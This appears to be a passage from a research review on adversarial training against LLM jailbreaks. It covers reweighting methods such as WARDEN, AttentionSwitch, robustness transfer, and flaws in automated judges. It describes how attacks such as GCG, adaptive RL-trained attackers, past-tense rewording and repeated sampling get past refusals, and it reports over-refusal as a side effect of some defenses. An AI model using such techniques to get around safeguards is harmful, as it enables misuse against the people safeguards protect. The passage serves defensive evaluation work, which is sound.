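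Hu, Niu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic and name two causes. First, developers train with a smooth loss but care about the error rate, and a model with a robust loss need not have a robust error rate. Second, the ambiguity set is too flexible. The adversary can set each example's weight independently, so it gives more weight to examples with higher loss.

Their remedy is to group the examples and let the adversary change only each group's weight. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error over reweighted groups was 36.6% after ordinary training, 34.7% after plain DRO and 22.5% after grouped DRO. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3% with grouping. Plain DRO had a higher average ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight datasets.

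For misuse, the groups might be languages or ways of disguising a request. If they were languages, the classifier that failed in one language would have a worst-group error of 100%, and the one with scattered mistakes would have about 6%.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) later reached a similar conclusion in a different way, for models with more parameters than training examples. In a linear model trained with squared loss, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the solutions that training can reach fits all the data. Training therefore ends at that solution however the examples are weighted, provided the training loss goes to zero. The paper extends this result to very wide neural networks and shows that regularization doesn't help unless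 it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

### WARDEN

Despite these results, reweighting has improved the robustness of some language models. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues introduce WARDEN, which adds KL reweighting to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. The base method generates its attacks as usual and computes a loss for each. WARDEN then replaces the average of those losses with

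$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}$$

The temperature is $\lambda+\kappa$, and the small constant $\kappa$ keeps it above zero. The developer can learn $\lambda$ by gradient descent along with the model or solve for the best $\lambda$ at every step. Any utility loss stays a plain average, so WARDEN reweights only the harmful examples.

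The table shows average success rates for direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG on 40 *HarmBench* requests. It also shows the share of the 40 harmless requests written by Xhonneux and colleagues that each model answered. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CAT and CAPO baselines, while the MixAT baselines are released models.

| Model and base method | Attack success: base | $\lambda$ learned | $\lambda$ solved | Harmless answered: base | $\lambda$ learned | $\lambda$ solved |
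|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.50% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1.25% | 0% | – | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.00% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.50% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
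| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.50% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.13% | 1.25% | – | 90% | 100% | – |

The largest gain was for CAPO on Mistral, where solving for $\lambda$ cut the average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63%. Plain CAPO had left this model very weak, still complying with 67.5% of undisguised harmful requests. WARDEN reduced this to 32.5%, and reduced GCG's success rate from 55% to 27.5%. The resulting model was still less robust than Mistral trained with plain CAT.

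The smaller gains are harder to interpret. On Llama 3, the released CAT model had an average attack success rate of 1.25%, while the retrained one had 6.25%. That difference is larger than most of WARDEN's improvements to CAT.

WARDEN can also cause severe over-refusal. On Llama 3 with CAT, learning $\lambda$ reduced attack success to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of the harmless requests, or 26 of the 40. Zhang and colleagues discuss this as the main exception to a generally good balance, but the drop was even larger for CAPO on Zephyr, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The harmful examples with the highest losses may be those that most resemble harmless requests. If so, giving them more weight would teach the model to refuse both, but this wouldn't explain why Mistral still answered 95% of the harmless requests.

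### How the temperature affects the result

Zhang and colleagues varied WARDEN's settings for CAPO on Mistral. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger radii, while general performance hardly changed. They suggest that a larger radius puts too much weight on a few examples.

They also compared ways of choosing $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, the average attack success rate was 53.6%, which was worse than with plain CAPO. Learning $\lambda$ from a starting value of 5 gave 36.9%, and solving for it gave 20.6%. They conclude that the weights need to adapt to each batch. When they solved for $\lambda$, it quickly fell, which made the weights more uneven.

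CAPO's losses probably vary too much for one temperature to suit the whole training run. With $\beta=0.25$, its loss is $(h-2)^2$, where a larger $h$ means the model favors the refusal more strongly than the original model did. An attack with $h=-8$ has a loss of 100, and one with $h=0$ has a loss of 4. At a temperature of 5, the first would get nearly all the weight. Once all the losses are well below 5, the same temperature gives almost equal weights.

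More uneven weights are unlikely to explain why learning $\lambda$ instead of fixing it gave an improvement of almost 17 percentage points. The derivative of WARDEN's objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q)$, which is never more than $\varepsilon$. With the radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.001 listed for this model, an ordinary gradient step can lower $\lambda$ by at most 0.0001, so $\lambda$ would fall by less than 0.04 over the 360 steps that Xhonneux and colleagues used for CAPO. Some of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs.

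An example can have a high loss even when the attack failed. CAPO's loss is the same at $h=0$ as at $h=4$, where the model is already past its target, so WARDEN gives examples at both values the same extra weight.

The number of attacks in a batch also affects the weights, because WARDEN compares losses only within a batch. If the developer split the four prompts in the earlier example into two batches of two, then at a temperature of 1 the hard example would get 88% of the weight in its own batch and none in the other, for an average of 44% instead of 71%. In the original settings, a CAT batch has eight harmful examples and a CAPO batch has 64. This could be one reason WARDEN helped CAPO more on Mistral and Zephyr, though plain CAPO also left more room for improvement on those models.

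### Whether WARDEN contradicts the theorems

WARDEN's results don't contradict the theorems, partly because its training violates some of their assumptions and partly because the theorems don't predict how a model will respond to new attacks.

The first theorem doesn't apply to WARDEN's training because WARDEN uses a smooth loss. It would apply if the training reweighted the success or failure of each attack instead. The third theorem nearly applies to WARDEN with CAPO, because CAPO's loss is differentiable and depends on the single number $h$. If we hold the perturbations fixed and reweight the whole dataset at once, WARDEN is equivalent to CAPO with a steeper loss. But in practice, the perturbations change as the model does, and the weights depend on the batch. CAT fits the third theorem less well because its loss can be negative and its cut-offs apply separately to the toward and away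 losses.

The theorems' conclusion is almost trivial here because every example that WARDEN reweights is a harmful request that the model should refuse. The best classifier for those examples refuses everything, and ordinary training and DRO both push the model toward that result. Many different models can refuse all of these training prompts, and the theorems don't establish which of them will also resist GCG or answer harmless requests. A steeper loss could therefore lead to a model that does better or worse on either.

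The assumptions about the model matter more for the result of Zhai and colleagues, which requires a linear or very wide network that trains until it fits a fixed dataset. WARDEN fine-tunes a pretrained model for a limited number of steps, on attacks that change as the model does. After plain CAPO, Mistral complied with most direct requests, which suggests that training stopped well before the model learned to refuse reliably. The weights can still matter at that stage because they affect what the model learns first, so WARDEN may have helped partly by making faster progress in the same number of steps. One could test this by training plain CAPO for longer and checking whether the gap closes.

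Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can beat ordinary training on some easy tasks if the developer stops training early. They add that earlier comparisons on real applications showed no significant improvement even with early stopping.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Reweighting can't put weight on an attack that is missing from the data, because a set defined by the KL divergence excludes any distribution with weight on new prompts. In the earlier example, reweighting can raise the average loss on variants of prompts A and B to at most 1.1, but at any radius it can't put weight on prompt C, which was missing from the data and had a worst-case loss of 2.4.

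Some divergences, such as the reversed KL divergence that Kuhn and colleagues describe, do allow weight on new prompts. They don't solve this problem, because the developer would still have to find those prompts to train on them.

A model can still become more robust to an attack it never trained on, if that attack resembles the training examples in some way. For instance, CAPO doesn't train on GCG suffixes, but adding WARDEN halved GCG's success rate on Mistral. The four attacks in these tests didn't include PAIR, translation or the past tense, so the results don't show whether reweighting helps against the rewordings that most often get past embedding-based training. Zhang and colleagues warn that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

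Grouping the examples has the same limitation, since a group with no examples has no loss to reweight. The developer first needs a source of new prompts, such as the diffusion model that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues use in DAT. DAT already favors hard examples by keeping only the most effective prompts, but a developer could also apply WARDEN to those prompts.

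## How to tell whether robustness carries over to new attacks

A drop in GCG's success rate, like the one WARDEN achieved on Mistral, is evidence of robustness to new attacks only if GCG really differs from the attacks used in training and nothing else explains the drop.

### Three kinds of transfer

Robustness transfers across requests if a model trained to resist an attack on some harmful requests also resists it on others. It transfers across attack families if the model also resists attacks that find prompts in a different way, as when training against GCG protects against PAIR. It transfers across search spaces if training against changes to embeddings or activations also protects against text attacks. Testing a CAT model with PAIR on new requests changes all three at once, because CAT perturbs embeddings and PAIR searches over text.

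To measure transfer, let $S(\theta,a,D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ on requests $D$ against a model $\theta$. Let $\theta_{\mathcal A}$ be a model trained against adversary class $\mathcal A$, and $\theta_0$ the same model trained on the same refusals without an adversary. If $a$ or $D$ was not part of the training, the adversary's contribution is

$$S(\theta_0,a,D)-S(\theta_{\mathcal A},a,D)$$

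For example, suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the original model, 45% after refusal training alone and 15% after adversarial training. Using the adversary then accounts for 30 of the 45 percentage points of improvement.

A model that resists fixed jailbreak templates can still fail against an attacker trained on it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) first tested models with fixed templates, which succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B and 62.6% against Qwen3-8B. It then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each model on 15 requests, and tested each attacker on 85 others. These attackers succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The template test alone would have made GPT-OSS-20B look much safer than Qwen3-8B.

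*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), citing Nasr and colleagues, likewise reports that attackers who know how a defense works can bypass most existing guardrails. But an adaptive attack isn't always the harder test. In the activation-consistency study, the templates succeeded 51.0% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B with one of the two defenses, compared with 36% for the trained attacker.

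### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in robustness to the adversary class, researchers should give each method the same base model, seed requests, refusal data and total compute, including the compute used for the search. Few of the comparisons in earlier sections meet all these conditions, although CHASE's control experiment came close by changing only the source of the attack prompts.

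The models should also answer the same share of benign prompts, because a model can become more robust just by refusing more. A developer can adjust the weight of the utility loss until the shares match. If they can't be matched, the developer can report robustness at several levels of compliance with benign prompts.

An attack's success rate can also change with the details of how it is run, without any further safety training. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable ways. It succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended chat template and on 85% with the default template of a popular software library. Storing the model's parameters at lower precision reduced the first figure to 71%, and leaving out the system message reduced it to 47%.

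Many differences between methods could also be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Several of the experiments above used 40 requests, and for 20 successes in 40 the same method gives an interval from about 34% to 66%. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping a small, predefined set of requests for quick experiments and using the full benchmark for main claims. They also want training and test requests kept separate and new test requests released regularly, perhaps every quarter, because training on data that resembles a benchmark makes a model look more robust than it is.

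### Average success and success by any attack

Suppose researchers try three attacks on ten requests, numbered 1 to 10. The table shows which requests each attack breaks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average success | Success by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 20% | 60% |

Model B is more robust on average, but an attacker who tries every attack breaks twice as many requests on it as on model A. The any-attack rate is usually more relevant to misuse, because a persistent attacker needs only one harmful reply. But adding attacks can raise this rate and never lower it, so it is comparable only between models tested with the same attacks. A single attack can also largely determine the rate, as the diffusion attack did in DAT's any-attack scores.

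Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this chance is 98%. Training that cuts $p$ from 10% to 1% looks like a tenfold improvement against one attempt but makes almost no difference against 392.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose the number 392 because of an earlier study comparing two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 31% for GCG, scored on one reply per request, and 89% for its own method, scored on the best of 392 replies. It concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates measure different things.

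They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 undisguised requests 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were hardly harmful, so the 83% overstates how often repetition alone produces something dangerous.

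### When the judge errs more on one model than another

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of replies that are harmful. If a judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have $\alpha=0.5$ and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

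Adversarial training could create this kind of bias by changing how a model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to a reply's style, could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. If half of the replies were harmful, a 24-point increase would lower the measured success rate by 12 points without making the model safer.

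Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a simpler flaw in a judge that searched for refusal phrases. It recognized only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 replies as successful attacks when they were refusals with curly apostrophes. This judge gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model used as the judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked the language model's judgments against human labels, so even its rates are provisional.

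### Human checks on automated judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judges with human labels on a larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 *HarmBench* requests. They collected replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, the cutoff Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues used. Human raters then scored 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

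By the paper's counts, the raters considered only 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also says that higher harmfulness ratings were less common. The raters looked for compliance and did not require the instructions to work, so even fewer replies would have counted as harmful under a stricter standard.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. On replies to direct requests, *HarmBench*'s classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They also measured how often another judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figure ranged from 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG guided by a judge, to 64% for ordinary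 GCG. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

Judges may still do better than chance across all replies. The sample behind these results contained only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. It also contained no replies from adversarially trained models, so it is unclear how reliable judges are on those.

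An attack's measured success rate can be too high when the attack uses the judge to choose among replies. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly marks one reply in 1,000 as compliant, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts counts as a success.

GCG-REINFORCE can inflate its results more directly, because it optimizes its suffix to raise the judge's score. Human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as the attacks progressed. This is only limited evidence of inflation, because the sample left out most refusals and so couldn't show an attack turning refusals into compliance.

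To correct for the judge's false alarms, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction can only lower a rate, because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. The researchers also suggest collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting the attack as successful.

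### The debate over simpler measures

Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should avoid some of these problems by testing simpler behaviors. For example, software can detect whether a model has used a slur without a judge. Researchers could also train a model to reveal a key only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute a failed attack to a weak search rather than a robust model.

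That distinction is hard to make with ordinary jailbreaks. In image classification, researchers could check an evaluation by removing all limits on the attacker, who should then always succeed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, also favor well-defined problems for research on understanding robustness, such as jailbreaks limited to added text of a fixed length. They accept looser definitions of harm when the purpose is to demonstrate a real vulnerability. They warn that newer models may be harder to attack on average without being much more robust in the worst case.

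The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss, is that simple tests can miss real misuse. For example, people discovered that requests phrased in the past tense get past refusals, which automated attacks had not revealed. Real attackers also have to get past filters and monitoring, which tests of the model alone leave out.

Simple tests are therefore most useful for measuring search error, for example by checking whether a model still holds up against a longer search of the same space. They are poor at revealing coverage error, because the test's designers choose which disguises to include. To support a claim about misuse in general, people or attacker models also need to look for disguises the designers didn't think of.

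### AttentionSwitch

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to make the choice of adversary much less important. The defense leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between one-fifth and five that depends on the prompt. This adds roughly 10,000 parameters to a model with billions. Training uses 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 ordinary requests paired with the model's usual answers.

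In the main version, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five handwritten jailbreaks and five GCG prompts. Averaged over five models and nine attack families, this version rejected 96.58% of attacks, compared with 96.44% for a version trained only on plain requests. The table shows the share of attacks that each version failed to reject.

| Harmful examples in training | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B | OpenChat 7B | Vicuna 13B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
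|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 12.53% | 38.30% | 56.78% | 22.17% | 14.18% | 28.79% |
| Plain requests | 1.28% | 6.52% | 6.90% | 1.23% | 1.89% | 3.56% |
| GCG prompts | 1.13% | 4.07% | 7.04% | 0.71% | 1.13% | 2.82% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0.05% | 2.51% | 5.86% | 0% | 0% | 1.68% |
| All three | 0.43% | 7.90% | 8.42% | 0.24% | 0.14% | 3.42% |

Training on plain requests and training on all three families gave nearly equal results overall because larger differences on individual models cancelled out. Training on all three did better on Llama, Vicuna and Gemma but worse on DeepSeek and OpenChat. Models trained only on handwritten jailbreaks let through less than half as many attacks as models trained on plain requests, and over-refused only slightly more. The difference was larger for PAIR, which succeeded 1.5% of the time after training on handwritten jailbreaks, 6.2% after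 plain requests and 7.7% after GCG prompts. The choice of training examples therefore mattered, even though most attacks failed against every version.

These differences are small compared with the possible errors. Obidov and colleagues checked their judge, WildGuard, on 180 replies to harmful prompts, and its labels differed from a human annotator's on 3.9% of them, which is more than the average failure rate of any trained version. They repeated the training with different random seeds only for the version with all three families.

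The near tie may have occurred because the defense has few parameters. It can only strengthen or weaken heads the model already has, so it may be less able to memorize the wording of its training prompts. Models given standard fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected 96.14% of attacks but answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests, compared with 97.68% for AttentionSwitch. Rescaling every head instead of 20% of them reduced the rejection rate to 92.26%. Obidov and colleagues ran these comparisons only with examples from all three families, so they don't show whether plain requests would be less effective in a more flexible model.

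A stronger reason for doubt is that the main tests used attacks that had not adapted to the defense. When GCG and PAIR optimized their prompts against the defended models, their average success rate against the version trained on plain requests rose from 5.3% to 14.8%. On Llama 3.1, PAIR's success rate rose from 1.7% to 21.7%, not far below its 28.5% against the undefended model. Obidov and colleagues ran these adaptive attacks only on the version trained on plain requests, so the near tie might disappear if attackers could adapt to both.

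The adversary class may still matter less than other studies suggest when a model already rejects most attacks, as these did on average. Training on a few plain examples might strengthen such a model's tendency to refuse enough that it also rejects many attacks with ready-made disguises. But none of the versions was trained against an adversary that kept searching for the current model's weaknesses, so the experiment compares small sets of examples and provides little evidence about the effects of an adversary's search space, aim or budget. Testing those effects would require training the same few parameters against different adversaries, matching the resulting models' compliance with benign prompts, and letting new attackers adapt to each model.

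### A checklist for claims that robustness generalizes

1. Which requests, attack families and search spaces in the test were absent from training?
2. How does the model compare with one trained on the same refusals without an adversary?
3. Do the compared models answer the same share of benign prompts, including ones that look suspicious?
4. Did the attackers adapt to the finished model, or did they reuse prompts made for another?
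5. How many attacks and attempts did each model face, and does the ranking change when success by any attack counts?
6. Has anyone checked the judge against human labels for these models and these attacks?
7. Is the improvement larger than the likely errors from sampling, judging and differences between training runs?
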